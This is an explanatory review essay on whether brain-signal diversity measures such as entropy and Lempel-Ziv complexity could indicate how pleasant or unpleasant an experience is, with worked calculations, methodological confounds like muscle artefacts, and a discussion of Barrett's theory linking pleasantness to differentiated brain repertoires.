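# Can neural variability or complexity show whether an experience is pleasant or unpleasant?

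## Valence, richness and what it would mean to measure one by the other

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is. It ranges from negative (grief, nausea) through neutral to positive (relief, delight). Psychologists usually measure it by asking people how they feel. Neuroscientists use diversity measures to summarise how varied or unpredictable a stretch of brain activity is. The best known are entropy and Lempel-Ziv complexity. These measures fall in deep anaesthesia and rise under psychedelic drugs, so they are related to experience. Whether they also carry information about valence is an open question.

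A measure of pleasantness that does not rely on self-report would be most useful for those who cannot say how they feel. Nurses can score a newborn's crying and grimacing, but these are only behaviour, and a sick or sedated infant may show little of either. A patient who does not respond after a brain injury may still be conscious, and the people deciding on treatment cannot ask whether the patient is comfortable or in misery. Animals are the largest group that cannot report. In each case, researchers would have to test the measure on people who can report and then assume that it also works for these groups.

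### Valence and arousal, and how people rate them

Most psychologists describe feelings with at least two dimensions, including valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and arousal, which is how activated or calm a person feels. Excitement is pleasant and activated, calm is pleasant and deactivated, distress is unpleasant and activated, and tiredness is usually unpleasant and deactivated.

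Researchers do not fully agree on what valence is. In *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence*, Walle and Dukes (2023) informally surveyed 175 people, mostly affective scientists, and 79% chose "a subjective feeling of good or bad" from five descriptions. The same people also rated each description out of 100, giving averages of about 40 both to how well something fits one's goals and to the tendency to approach or avoid it. This report is about the feeling, since something can have a goal of sorts, as a thermostat does, and presumably feel nothing.

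The most popular rating tool is the Self-Assessment Manikin, a row of cartoon figures that usually has nine points. The figures range from frowning to smiling for valence, and from sleepy to wide awake for arousal. Betella and Verschure (2016), in *The Affective Slider*, compared it with a pair of on-screen sliders. They showed 309 online participants 60 photographs each from the International Affective Picture System, a standard collection, and about half the participants used each tool. Across 1,178 pictures, average ratings from the two tools correlated at 0.85 for valence and 0.86 for arousal. The new Manikin ratings correlated with the collection's older published norms at 0.90 for valence but only 0.58 for arousal. Among the pictures with the highest published arousal, the new and published arousal ratings did not correlate. Published arousal norms are therefore a poor substitute for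 participants' own ratings.

Very different unpleasant experiences can also get similar valence scores. Walle and Dukes point out that, in the same picture collection, a dead body pulled through a street scores 1.98 and a toilet full of vomit scores 1.89. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but fear raises people's perception of risk and anger lowers it, which *Levels of Valence* presents as a difficulty for any one-dimensional account. The wording of a scale can also group different feelings together. In *NEVi*, a 2026 collection of negative emotional videos, the lowest point on the valence scale covers both despair and boredom.

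Some scales that sound like measures of valence also measure activation. *There is no happiness in positive affect* (2024) explains that, in one widely used model, "positive affect" runs from excited to sluggish and "negative affect" from distressed to relaxed. A drowsy, contented person can therefore score low on positive affect, and a brain measure that tracked only alertness could correlate quite well with the score.

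It also matters what participants rate. In *Core Affect Dynamics*, Petrolini and Viola (2020) adopt the psychologist James Russell's distinction between a person's feeling and the power of an object or event to change that feeling. Someone can know that a stranger's funeral is a sad event without feeling sad. If experimenters ask how unpleasant a film is, the answers may describe the film better than they describe how the scanned viewers felt.

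The timing of the rating also matters. In *Suffering* (2016), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes small pilot studies in which philosophy students received ten text messages a day for a week. Each time, they judged whether they would take the moment just past into an afterlife made of repeated moments. They accepted about 31% of the moments, and about 28% in a version that didn't mention an afterlife. The low scores surprised the participants, and many began to argue that the tally did not matter. Metzinger says the data cannot count as significant, and a moment not worth reliving may be merely neutral. Still, people's general sense of how a week went seems able to differ from their judgments of its moments, so a ten-minute brain recording needs a rating of the same ten minutes.

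The more closely valence and arousal are related, the more easily a measure of one could be mistaken for a measure of the other. In *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*, Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed relations in eight data sets of 80 to 1,417 people. On average they found a weak V-shaped relation, with arousal lowest at neutral valence and rising towards both ends, but individuals differed widely. In *On the relationship between valence and arousal in samples across the globe*, Yik, Mues and colleagues (2023) asked 8,590 students in 33 societies to recall their clearest moment from the day before. In the pooled data, arousal rose with positive valence but not with negative valence. Valence accounted for 5% of the variance in arousal in Finland and 43% in Beijing. Pictures can produce the opposite slope. *Does it matter how you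 ask?* used 84 pictures of people in need of help and other social scenes, and found a correlation of −0.66 between valence and arousal, so the more unpleasant pictures tended to be more arousing.

If a diversity measure responded only to arousal, then with V-shaped ratings it would separate emotional moments from neutral ones, but not pleasant from unpleasant ones. It would look like a measure of pleasantness with the students' remembered moments, and like a measure of unpleasantness with the need-of-help pictures. To draw a conclusion about valence, an experimenter also has to collect arousal ratings and compare pleasant and unpleasant states at similar arousal.

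Physiologists use "arousal" to mean the degree of wakefulness, which *Neurobiological Underpinnings of Hyperarousal in Depression* distinguishes from emotional arousal. Petrolini and Viola think the two vary together closely enough for one to serve as a proxy for the other. Using this proxy is risky with diversity measures because they change with wakefulness, so drowsiness could lower a participant's score without making them feel any worse.

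### One scale or two

Using a rating from 1 to 9 means assuming that pleasant and unpleasant are opposite ends of one scale. In Russell's model they are, so a person cannot feel both at once. In the evaluative space model of the psychologists John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson, positive and negative affect are separate quantities that often move in opposite directions but can rise together.

Mixed feelings are the obvious test. In *Can people feel happy and sad at the same time?*, Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) found that most people in typical situations felt either happy or sad, but many who had just watched the film *Life Is Beautiful*, moved out of a dormitory or graduated reported feeling both. In *Eliciting mixed emotions*, Berrios, Totterdell and Kellett (2015) pooled 63 experiments on mixed feelings and found a moderate to large standardised effect of 0.77.

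The size of the effect depended on the method. Some experimenters gave participants one button to hold while they felt good and another to hold while they felt bad, and timed how long they held both. Others took the lower of two ratings, so that happiness of 4 and sadness of 2 gave a mixed-feelings score of 2. Studies that used the lower rating still found an effect, but a smaller one. Studies that asked people outright whether their feelings were mixed found larger effects, though asking directly may have prompted some people to say yes.

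Petrolini and Viola summarise two replies from Russell. People may flip quickly between the two feelings, as they do between the two images in the duck-rabbit drawing, or they may be reporting good and bad features of an event rather than two feelings. The button method makes slow alternation unlikely but cannot rule out fast alternation. Russell grants that both sides remain viable.

The dispute makes little difference to many comparisons. In *Does it matter how you ask?*, separate ratings of pleasantness and unpleasantness correlated at −0.87 across pictures, so either one largely predicts the other. These were averages per picture, however, which can hide mixed feelings in individual viewers. A single scale works less well near its middle. *Ratings of valence, arousal, happiness, anger, fear, sadness, disgust, and surprise*, in a discussion of Dutch words, observes that a bittersweet idea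 is typically rated near neutral on such a scale. A paper clip would presumably get a similar rating. Petrolini and Viola describe experiments in which pictures with neutral valence and high arousal on the usual scales scored high on both separate scales. A forced choice between "positive" and "negative" loses still more information, because greater positivity and lower negativity produce the same answer, as *Valence bias arises from both positive and negative responses to ambiguous stimuli* (2026) notes.

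A diversity measure gives one number. In principle, that number could track a position on a single scale from unpleasant to pleasant, or the balance between separate amounts of pleasant and unpleasant feeling, but nobody could recover both amounts from it. A single scale is good enough for comparing clearly pleasant states with clearly unpleasant ones. A neutral rating is ambiguous, because a film that makes people both happy and sad and a film that makes them feel very little might both average 5.

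### Richness, repertoire and being conscious at all

Richness is how much varied and detailed content an experience has. Repertoire is the set of states that a system can enter, or does enter over a period. Repertoire describes a system over time rather than a single experience, and it can be large when richness is low, or small when richness is high. Someone who sits in the dark and hears different piano notes one at a time has quite a few different experiences, but each is simple. Someone who looks at one crowded painting has a rich experience that changes slowly.

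That definition also mentions both the states a brain can enter and the states it does enter, and these differ. A person at a dull lecture enters few states but could enter as many as ever. A recording shows only the states the brain entered during that time, so any claim about which others it could have entered is an inference.

In everyday life, richness and valence seem to vary separately. A wedding party with music, food and many relatives is rich and can be pleasant. Being lost in a foreign railway station with loudspeakers blaring and a child crying is about as rich but unpleasant. Among simple experiences, lying in a warm bath with closed eyes is pleasant, while lying awake with a toothache that pushes out every other thought is unpleasant.

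These are armchair descriptions, and someone who thinks richness and valence are linked could dispute them. Metzinger describes pain as a shrinking of the space in which a person controls their own attention. On that view, the toothache may be narrower than the bath, even though both seem simple. Still, the four cases show that an experiment needs to vary richness and valence separately. If the pleasant material is also richer, the experimenter cannot tell which property the brain measure tracked.

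Consciousness, meaning whether there is any experience at all, differs from both valence and richness. Metzinger lists consciousness and negative valence as separate necessary conditions for suffering, alongside two others that concern the sense of self. On his account, people in dreamless sleep or deep coma do not suffer, because they are not conscious. An unconscious person has no valence, not even a neutral one, because there is no experience to rate. A person who is wide awake may still have an experience with very little in it. A drop in a diversity measure could therefore mean that someone has lost consciousness, has a simpler experience, or feels worse. Success in detecting anaesthesia supports only the first of these readings.

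### Correlate, marker, identity

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) records magnetic fields just outside the head. These signals arise when many neurons are active together, and they change within milliseconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds but show where it occurred to within a few millimetres.

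If a diversity measure from one of these recordings goes up when people feel better, the most modest conclusion is that it is a correlate of valence, meaning that it varies with valence in one setting. Supporting this requires recordings and ratings from the same people at the same time, a large enough sample and, ideally, a successful replication. Confounds do not refute a correlate, because even if the pleasant clips were also livelier, the measure still went up with pleasantness in that experiment.

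A marker has to show valence across settings, so a measure that tracks valence only through a confound would fail. Researchers would need to fix the measure and its direction in advance, then predict the ratings of new people watching new material. The prediction should also hold when the feeling comes from a drug or an injury instead of a film, and when pleasant and unpleasant states match in arousal and richness. Even more elaborate methods have difficulty with valence. *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching* (2025) describes an fMRI model, built from the changing connections between brain regions, that predicted arousal but was less successful with valence. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that the brain's representation of valence depends on context: pleasure at Sherlock's banter with Watson may look different in the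 brain from pleasure at a football team's victory. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that found no region whose activity consistently rose or fell with valence across studies. If the representation does depend on context, a measure could correlate well with valence in many films and still not qualify as a marker.

Using a marker in infants or animals also requires assuming that their brains follow the same rule as those of adults who can report their experiences. Experiments on these adults cannot prove that assumption, but it would be easier to believe if the marker worked across very different adults in very different states.

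The identity claim is that valence consists in the quantity. Temperature offers a rough comparison. A fast pulse correlates with fever, though climbing stairs also raises the pulse. A thermometer reading is a marker of temperature. The temperature of a simple gas consists in the average energy of its moving molecules. A marker can tolerate some errors, but a single well-established case in which the quantity rose while the feeling stayed the same or got worse would refute an identity. Supporters of the identity claim would also have to show that changing the quantity by any means changes the feeling to match, and explain which value is neutral and how mixed feelings fit in.

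Defenders of identity would also face what Metzinger calls the "metric problem". He argues that a quantitative theory of suffering must first settle what the smallest units of suffering are, and he proposes single moments of experience. Diversity can only be measured over a stretch of signal, often several seconds long. If a sharp pain lasts half a second, they have to explain how a number for the whole stretch could be the unpleasantness of that half-second.

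## How variability, entropy and complexity are computed from brain signals

A recording from one EEG electrode is a list of voltages. At 250 samples per second, ten seconds gives 2,500 numbers. Diversity measures reduce such a list, or several lists from different parts of the head, to a single number. Some depend on the size of the voltages and others on their order, so one measure can rise while another falls for the same recording. For example, the large slow waves of deep sleep raise the variance and lower the Lempel-Ziv complexity. Logarithms below are base 2 unless stated otherwise, so entropy is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

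### Variance and Shannon entropy

To compute variance, an analyst subtracts the mean voltage from every sample, squares the differences and averages them. The result, σ², is in microvolts squared, and its square root, σ, is the standard deviation. Anything that changes the size of the signal changes the variance, so a loose electrode, a thick skull or a slow drift from sweat can alter it even when brain activity is the same. In fMRI, head movement is a common source of variance that doesn't come from brain activity.

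Shannon entropy needs a list of possible states and the probability p of each:

H = −Σ p log p

Four equally likely states have an entropy of 2 bits. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits, because someone who always guesses the most common state is right half the time. Entropy is zero when one state is certain.

Voltage varies continuously, so analysts usually sort it into bins before computing entropy. The same recording gives an entropy of 4 bits with sixteen equally full bins and 5 bits with thirty-two. Cofré and Destexhe (2025), in *Entropy and Complexity Tools Across Scales in Neuroscience*, warn that the thresholds and the number of symbols (here, bins) are usually arbitrary. When there are many bins and the recording is short, some bins stay empty by chance and the entropy estimate tends to be too low.

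Shannon entropy of single values also does not depend on their order. Take two strings of sixteen digits:

- irregular: 0001101001000101
- alternating: 0101010101010101

The irregular string has ten 0s and six 1s, which gives 0.95 bits per digit. The alternating string has eight of each, which gives 1 bit, although anyone can predict its next digit.

The entropy rate deals with this problem. It is the average uncertainty about the next symbol given all the earlier ones. Aragón-Pérez, Mesa-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) define it in *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* as the entropy of blocks of symbols divided by the block length, as that length grows without limit. An endless string that alternates between 0 and 1 contains only two different blocks of any given length, one starting with 0 and one with 1. The block entropy stays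 at 1 bit as the length grows, so the rate goes to zero. For fair coin tosses, the rate stays at 1 bit per toss. Estimating the rate this way takes a lot of data, since even blocks of ten binary digits have 1,024 possible values.

### Differential entropy and the amplitude rule

Differential entropy replaces the list of probabilities with a density f(x), a curve whose height shows how common each voltage is:

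h(X) = −∫ f(x) log f(x) dx

Analysts often assume that the voltages follow a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

f(x) = (1/√(2πσ²)) exp(−(x − μ)²/(2σ²))

Minus the logarithm of this density is

−log f(x) = ½ log(2πσ²) + (log e)(x − μ)²/(2σ²)

Differential entropy is the average of that expression over all voltages. The first term is a constant. In the second, the average of (x − μ)² is σ², which cancels the σ² underneath it and leaves ½ log e. The sum is

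h(X) = ½ log(2πσ²) + ½ log e = ½ log(2πeσ²)

The differential entropy of a Gaussian signal therefore contains no information beyond its variance.

A second rule holds for signals of any shape. If an amplifier multiplies every voltage by a, the density becomes |a| times wider and |a| times lower. Minus its logarithm rises by log|a| everywhere, and so does the average:

h(aX) = h(X) + log|a|

Doubling a signal's amplitude adds one bit to its differential entropy. A Gaussian signal with a standard deviation of 10 microvolts has an entropy of about 5.4 bits, and at 20 microvolts it has 6.4 bits. If the analyst expresses the 10-microvolt signal in millivolts, its entropy is −4.6 bits. Zero therefore has no special meaning, and only differences between recordings in the same units can be interpreted.

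Many EEG studies first filter the signal into frequency bands, such as alpha (roughly 8 to 12 cycles per second). A filtered band swings around zero, so its variance is simply its average squared voltage, which is its power P. If the band is roughly Gaussian, then

h ≈ ½ log(2πe) + ½ log P ≈ 2.05 + ½ log P

For a Gaussian signal, differential entropy is half the logarithm of the power plus a constant. Real frequency bands are not exactly Gaussian, but the correction is often small. Even a pure sine wave, which is very far from Gaussian, has a differential entropy only 0.9 bits below that of a Gaussian signal with the same power. Doubling the sine wave's amplitude adds one bit, though the wave remains perfectly predictable.

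If "entropy" in some band is said to rise with a feeling, that may therefore mean only that power in the band rose. *Entropy and the Brain* (Keshmiri, 2020) reports that Zheng and Lu classified emotions from EEG better with entropy than with power spectral density. If they computed entropy with the Gaussian formula, the improvement came from putting power on a logarithmic scale, which can help a classifier, and not from measuring how varied the activity was.

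### Sample, multiscale and permutation entropy

Sample entropy depends on how often similar stretches of a signal continue in a similar way. The analyst takes every run of m consecutive samples and counts the pairs of runs that match, meaning that no sample differs from its counterpart by more than a tolerance r. This count is B. The analyst then lengthens every run by one sample and counts the pairs that still match, which gives A. With natural logarithms,

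SampEn = −ln(A/B)

If 1,000 pairs match and 600 of them still match one sample later, the sample entropy is 0.51. If all 1,000 still match, it is zero.

In *Caffeine induces age-dependent increases in brain complexity and criticality during sleep*, Thölke, Arcand-Lavigne and colleagues (2025) used the common settings of two-sample runs and a tolerance of 0.2 standard deviations. Because the tolerance scales with the signal's standard deviation, doubling the amplitude doesn't change the score. This scaling also makes the measure vulnerable to large artefacts. A few eye blinks increase the standard deviation and widen the tolerance, so ordinary samples match more easily and the score drops.

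Multiscale entropy repeats the calculation on smoothed copies of the signal. At scale 4, the analyst replaces each group of four samples with its average and computes sample entropy again. Doing this at many scales gives a curve rather than one number. Random noise partly cancels in the averages, so its sample entropy falls at longer scales if the analyst keeps the original tolerance. A signal with structure at many time scales can still have high sample entropy at those scales. Averaging also shortens the signal, so 1,000 samples leave only 50 points at scale 20.

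The choice of time scale can reverse a result. Keshmiri describes work by Miskovic and colleagues in which deep sleep lowered complexity at short time scales and raised it at long ones. Researchers testing a marker of valence therefore need to choose the time scale in advance.

Permutation entropy uses only the rank order of neighbouring samples. Suppose the voltages are 3, 5, 8, 6, 7, 2, and the analyst takes them in overlapping groups of three. The first group (3, 5, 8) goes lowest, middle, highest. The second (5, 8, 6) goes lowest, highest, middle, the third (8, 6, 7) goes highest, lowest, middle, and the fourth (6, 7, 2) goes middle, highest, lowest. Three samples can come in six orders. Four of those orders occur here, once each, so the Shannon entropy is 2 bits out of a possible 2.58.

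Permutation entropy ignores amplitude, which protects it from differences in skull thickness. However, a change of 0.1 microvolts counts as much as a change of 50. When brain activity is nearly flat, tiny amounts of amplifier noise can determine the rank orders and raise the score. Cofré and Destexhe describe a weighted version in which patterns with more variance count for more. This reduces the problem but makes the measure partly dependent on amplitude again.

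### Lempel-Ziv complexity

Lempel-Ziv complexity counts the distinct patterns in a string of symbols. To get a string from a brain signal, the analyst writes 1 for each sample above a threshold and 0 for each sample below it. The threshold is the signal's mean in *Effects of External Stimulation on Psychedelic State Neurodynamics* and its median in the caffeine study. *Mixing Bandt-Pompe and Lempel-Ziv approaches* (2013) explains the count as the smallest number of steps that can produce the string using only copying and pasting of earlier material. Each step copies as much as it can and then adds one new symbol.

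To parse a string by hand, start at the left and lengthen the current piece until it is something that has not occurred earlier. Then mark it off and start the next piece. The earlier occurrence may overlap the current piece, as long as it starts further left. The irregular string 0001101001000101 parses like this:

1. The first digit, **0**, is a pattern by itself.
2. The next piece starts with 0, which has occurred. So has 00, one place earlier. But 001 is new, so the second pattern is **001**.
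3. The next digit, 1, has occurred, but **10** has not.
4. Now 10 has occurred, but **100** has not.
5. Now 100 has occurred, but **1000** has not.
6. The last three digits, **101**, did occur earlier, at digits five to seven. The string stops before they can grow into something new, and the leftover piece counts as a pattern.

The complexity is six. The alternating string splits into 0, then 1, then a copy of earlier digits that runs to the end. That makes three patterns, and there would still be three if the string were a million digits long.

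Some software uses a different rule, which Lempel and Ziv published in 1978. Each new phrase is the shortest one that has not already been a complete phrase (*Universal Encryption of Individual Sequences Under Maximal Information Leakage*). A code notebook, *Short study of the Lempel-Ziv complexity*, uses a rule of this kind and gets seven phrases from sixteen alternating digits. The irregular string also splits into seven (0, 00, 1, 10, 100, 1000, 101), so the 1978 rule gives both strings the same count at this length. Counts from different programs are comparable only if the programs use the same rule.

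Longer strings contain more patterns, so analysts usually normalise the count c by the length n:

C = c log(n) / n

For long strings from a steady source, this value approaches the entropy rate, which is 1 for fair coin tosses and 0 for a repeating string. Sixteen digits is far too short for this to hold. Log n is then 4, so the irregular string scores 6 × 4/16 = 1.5 and the alternating one scores 3 × 4/16 = 0.75. Neither value makes sense as an entropy rate, because a binary digit cannot carry more than 1 bit and the alternating string should score 0.

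Length alone does not completely solve this. Nunes, Estevez-Rams and colleagues (2013), in *Properties of maximum Lempel-Ziv complexity strings*, constructed binary strings with as many patterns as possible and found that their complexity exceeded n/log n at lengths up to a million digits. These strings are not random, because a short program can build them by going through all strings of length one, then two, then three, and adding each one that has not yet occurred. When the researchers flipped 6% of the digits at random, the estimated entropy rate fell to 0.89 of its original value. The string with the highest Lempel-Ziv complexity is therefore not the most random one, although brain recordings are unlikely to resemble these strings.

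The count works well for more ordinary sources. Aragón-Pérez and colleagues tested it on three simple artificial sources with known entropy rates. With each curve rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the estimates followed the general trend of the true curve at 256 symbols and almost matched it above about 1,000. Sources in which distant symbols affect each other tend to need longer strings. Splitting the signal into more than two levels also requires more data, because the string has to be long relative to the number of possible symbols.

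Turning voltages into 0s and 1s removes amplitude, so the amplitude rule does not apply, but it introduces other distortions. If the voltage drifts slowly upwards, the first half of the recording may be mostly 0s and the second half mostly 1s, which lowers the count. Very fast sampling also lowers the count, because neighbouring samples hardly differ and the same digit repeats. With several electrodes, the analyst can average their separate counts or join their digits into one string. Only the joined string gives a lower count when the electrodes carry the same activity.

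### The perturbational complexity index

All the measures so far use spontaneous brain activity. The perturbational complexity index uses the brain's response to a magnetic pulse, which researchers deliver through a coil held against the head to make the neurons under it fire. They record the EEG response to many pulses and average it, which cancels most activity unrelated to the pulse. They then estimate which parts of the cortex responded and when. They write the result as a grid, with a row for each place, a column for each moment, and a 1 wherever the response was stronger than chance would explain. Finally, they compress the grid, usually with the Lempel-Ziv method, and divide the compressed size by the largest value it could have, which gives an index from 0 to 1.

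A response scores low if it stays near the coil and dies out, which leaves the grid nearly empty, or if it spreads everywhere in the same form, which makes the rows copies of each other. A high score requires a response that reaches many places and differs between them, which is why researchers developed the index as a test of consciousness. Random background activity raises the index much less than it raises ordinary Lempel-Ziv complexity.

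The index can be inaccurate if the pulse is too weak or hits an unsuitable spot. The pulse can also cause errors by making scalp muscles twitch. The coil clicks loudly enough to produce a response in the brain's hearing areas, so researchers usually play masking noise. Each score summarises many pulses over several minutes, so the index is poorly suited to following a feeling that changes during a film.

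### Why random noise scores high

In white noise, every sample is independent, so earlier samples don't help predict the next one and a compression program can shorten the signal very little. Two independent Gaussian samples lie within 0.2 standard deviations of each other about 11% of the time, whatever came before them. About 11% of matching runs therefore still match one sample later, which gives a sample entropy of −ln(0.11), or about 2.2. The table gives the scores that the definitions imply for white noise and a steady sine wave.

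| Measure | Effect of doubling the amplitude | White noise | Finely sampled sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | Four times larger | Depends on amplitude | Depends on amplitude |
| Differential entropy | One bit higher | Depends on amplitude | Depends on amplitude |
| Sample entropy (m = 2, r = 0.2) | None | About 2.2 | Close to 0 |
| Permutation entropy (three samples) | None | 2.58 bits, the maximum | About 1 bit |
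| Normalised Lempel-Ziv complexity, long recording | None | About 1 | Close to 0 |

A bad electrode can therefore make a brain look more complex. Cofré and Destexhe give this as a reason to remove noise before computing entropy, but add that the choice of filter can change the result enough to prevent replication.

Thölke and colleagues distinguish measures that keep rising with randomness, such as entropy and Lempel-Ziv complexity, from measures that peak somewhere between order and randomness. They put Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, in the second group. This is odd, because random strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity, as Nunes and colleagues point out. The distinction matters for any theory about experience because few people would expect an experience to become richer or more pleasant without limit as brain activity approached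 pure noise.

### Neural complexity and integrated information

Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman proposed a measure in 1994 that does peak in the middle. Their neural complexity depends on how much the parts of a system share. If A and B are two halves of a system, their mutual information is

MI(A; B) = H(A) + H(B) − H(A, B)

The mutual information between two groups of parts, A and B, is zero when they are independent and grows as each carries more information about the other. To compute neural complexity, the analyst divides the system into a group of k parts and the rest, averages the mutual information between the two over all groups of that size, and adds up the averages from k = 1 to half the number of parts.

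Neural complexity can fall as entropy rises. Suppose eight brain regions are each on or off with equal probability. If all eight are independent, the entropy is 8 bits, but any two separate groups of regions have zero mutual information, so the neural complexity is also zero. If all eight always do the same thing, the entropy is 1 bit. However the regions are divided into two groups, the groups share that bit, and adding this up over the four possible sizes of the smaller group gives a neural complexity of 4. If the regions instead form four independent pairs, with identical activity within each pair, the entropy is 4 bits and the neural complexity is about 7.1, higher than in either extreme.

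The measure is hard to use on real recordings because computing it requires the entropies of many combinations of regions, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as regions are added. Neighbouring electrodes also pick up the same sources, so their signals share information even when the brain regions beneath them do not.

Tononi later developed integrated information theory, a theory of what consciousness is, which uses the word "repertoire" in a special sense. A cause repertoire gives the probabilities of the system's possible states a moment ago, given its present state. An effect repertoire gives the same probabilities for the next moment. Both describe how the system's parts affect each other, whereas the repertoire of a recording is a list of the states the brain visited.

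In a simple example, two units each copy the other's last state. If the first is now on and the second off, then a moment ago the first must have been off and the second on, so the cause repertoire gives that past state a probability of 1. If the present state were unknown, each of the four possible past states would have a probability of 1/4, so knowing the present state removes 2 bits of uncertainty. If a researcher cuts the connections between the units and feeds them random input, the present state no longer reveals the past, and each past state again has a probability of 1/4. Integrated information measures how much information is lost in this way under the cut that causes the smallest loss. According to the theory, a system's experience is identical to the whole structure of its causes and effects.

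In this example, a narrower cause repertoire has lower entropy and carries more information. High entropy in a brain recording therefore cannot be used as a measure of high integrated information. Integrated information also cannot be calculated in full for a whole brain, because the calculation needs the system's behaviour from every possible state, and thirty on-off units already have more than a billion states. Researchers have proposed substitutes that can be computed from recordings, and *A Compression-Complexity Measure of Integrated Information* (2016) uses the Lempel-Ziv count for this purpose. A result with such a substitute tests the theory only to the extent that the substitute behaves like integrated information.

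### Surrogates, equal lengths and muscle activity

Lempel-Ziv complexity and sample entropy both depend heavily on a signal's power spectrum, or how much of its power lies at each frequency. Slow waves make neighbouring samples similar and lower the scores, while fast activity raises them. Thölke and colleagues recorded sleep EEG from 40 people after caffeine and after a placebo. Caffeine raised the complexity scores, but it also flattened the power spectrum, which can raise complexity by itself. The higher scores may therefore be the same change measured in a second way.

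Phase-randomised surrogates can separate the two. Any recording is a sum of sine waves, each with an amplitude and a phase, which is the point in its cycle where it starts. The analyst keeps the amplitudes, replaces the phases with random ones and adds the waves up again. The surrogate has the same variance and power spectrum as the recording but loses any structure that depended on how the waves lined up. A sharp spike, for example, needs many waves to peak together, so randomising the phases turns it into a smooth, irregular signal. With several electrodes, the analyst adds the same random phase shift to all of them at each frequency, which preserves their correlations.

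The analyst makes perhaps a hundred surrogates for each recording and computes the measure on each. Suppose complexity is 10% higher during pleasant films. If the surrogates' complexity is also 10% higher, the spectrum explains the difference. If the surrogates' complexity is the same for all films, the extra complexity lies in the timing of the waves. A difference in the spectrum may still reflect a real change in the brain, but a simple power analysis would have found it, and "complexity" would be a misleading name for it.

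Another kind of surrogate is made by randomly shuffling the 0s and 1s, which keeps the proportion of 1s but destroys the order. For short recordings, dividing the original sequence's Lempel-Ziv count by the shuffled sequence's count therefore gives a more realistic scale than dividing it by n/log n. Shuffling does not control for the signal's spectrum.

Recordings also need the same length, sampling rate and filters in every condition, because normalisation only partly removes the effect of length. Thölke and colleagues used 20-second pieces at 256 samples per second, or 5,120 digits each. The formula predicts about 416 patterns for a random string of that length. But they had also filtered out activity above 32 cycles per second, and a signal that slow cannot change much between samples 4 milliseconds apart, so it will contain well under 416 patterns. A score of 0.4 from one laboratory and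 0.6 from another may differ only because the filters did. When two films differ in length, the safest way to compare them is to cut both recordings into equal pieces and average the scores.

Muscle activity is the most serious problem for research on valence. Muscles in the scalp, face and jaw produce fast, irregular voltages that are often larger than the brain's, and these can raise entropy and complexity much as noise does. People smile at pleasant films and frown or clench their teeth at unpleasant ones, so a measure could separate the two kinds of film by detecting muscle activity rather than brain activity. Surrogates would not help, because they preserve the power from muscles as well as from the brain.

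Filtering out high frequencies removes much of the muscle activity, but it also removes fast brain activity and leaves some muscle activity at lower frequencies. Many researchers use independent component analysis, which splits the recording into separate sources, and delete the sources that look like muscle. Choosing which sources to delete takes judgement, so it is best if the person choosing does not know which film was playing. Electrodes on the cheek and brow also help, because they record smiling and frowning directly. If a difference in complexity is largest at the forehead and temples, and disappears once the analyst accounts for the cheek and brow recordings, muscle is the more likely explanation.

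## Theories that derive pleasantness from complexity or uncertainty

In some theories, pleasantness rises or falls steadily with complexity or uncertainty. In others, it peaks at a middle level or depends on whether the level is rising or falling. Depending on the theory, what is complex or uncertain may be the brain's activity, the picture a person is looking at or the person's beliefs. The diversity measures in the previous section describe only the brain's activity.

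### Richer experience as better experience

The taste of a strawberry and the end of an exam are both pleasant, but it is hard to find a sensation they share. Barrett (2022), in *Imaginative Culture and the Enriched Nature of Positive Experience*, adds the case of someone who binges on chocolate. The chocolate goes from pleasant to unpleasant, yet the eater would struggle to say what in the taste has changed. Barrett therefore thinks pleasantness is an improvement, or "enrichment", of experience as a whole rather than an extra sensation.

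Barrett contrasts this with the idea of "pleasure buttons", brain mechanisms that respond in the same way to anything that triggers them. His example is the psychologist Steven Pinker's description of music as "auditory cheesecake". If songs only pressed buttons, two songs that pressed them equally hard would be equally enjoyable. Barrett thinks this doesn't fit well with how people listen to music, because their enjoyment builds over time and often depends on small details of a particular singer's performance.

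Barrett doesn't think that rich content is the same as pleasantness, although the obvious way to develop the idea is to say that pleasant experiences have richer content. Barrett borrows an account of richness from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, in which an experience is richer when it has more distinct parts and they contrast more strongly. A black circle on a white background has strong contrast but few parts, television static has many parts but weak contrast, and a stained-glass window has many parts and strong contrast. Yet simple experiences can be pleasant, such as the taste of candy or the faint hiss of a noise machine, and people can notice a rich contrast without enjoying it.

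Barrett therefore looks at the states that the brain can reach rather than the content of experience. His "dynamic repertoire" includes only states that are stable enough to tell apart, so a noisy system that passes through a huge number of configurations may have a small repertoire. He compares the repertoire to the human body's ability to sit, stand, walk or run. When someone is tired, sitting becomes more stable relative to the other three, but all four are still possible. A repertoire can therefore change even if the number of states stays the same. Barrett proposes that valence depends on "differentiated-ness", which combines the number of states with their relative stability, with more of it feeling good and less of it feeling bad.

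Barrett says that entropy does not measure differentiated-ness, because entropy reflects the size of the repertoire but not its stability. Suppose brain A moves among 100 equally likely states and brain B among 10. A has the higher entropy, 6.6 bits against 3.3. B could still have more differentiated-ness if its states are more stable, but Barrett gives no formula, so it is hard to say how much more stable they would need to be. If stability is 1 in A and 5 in B on some arbitrary scale, multiplying the number of states by stability gives 100 for A and 50 for B. Multiplying the logarithm of the number by stability gives 6.6 for A and 16.6 for B. Both formulas seem reasonable, but A would feel better under the first and B under the second.

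Barrett is also unclear about whether pleasantness depends on the level of differentiated-ness or on a change in it. He first writes that an increase in differentiated-ness causes positive feelings, then that a good feeling is a highly differentiated one. If someone's differentiated-ness falls from very high to fairly high, the first version predicts an unpleasant feeling and the second a pleasant one.

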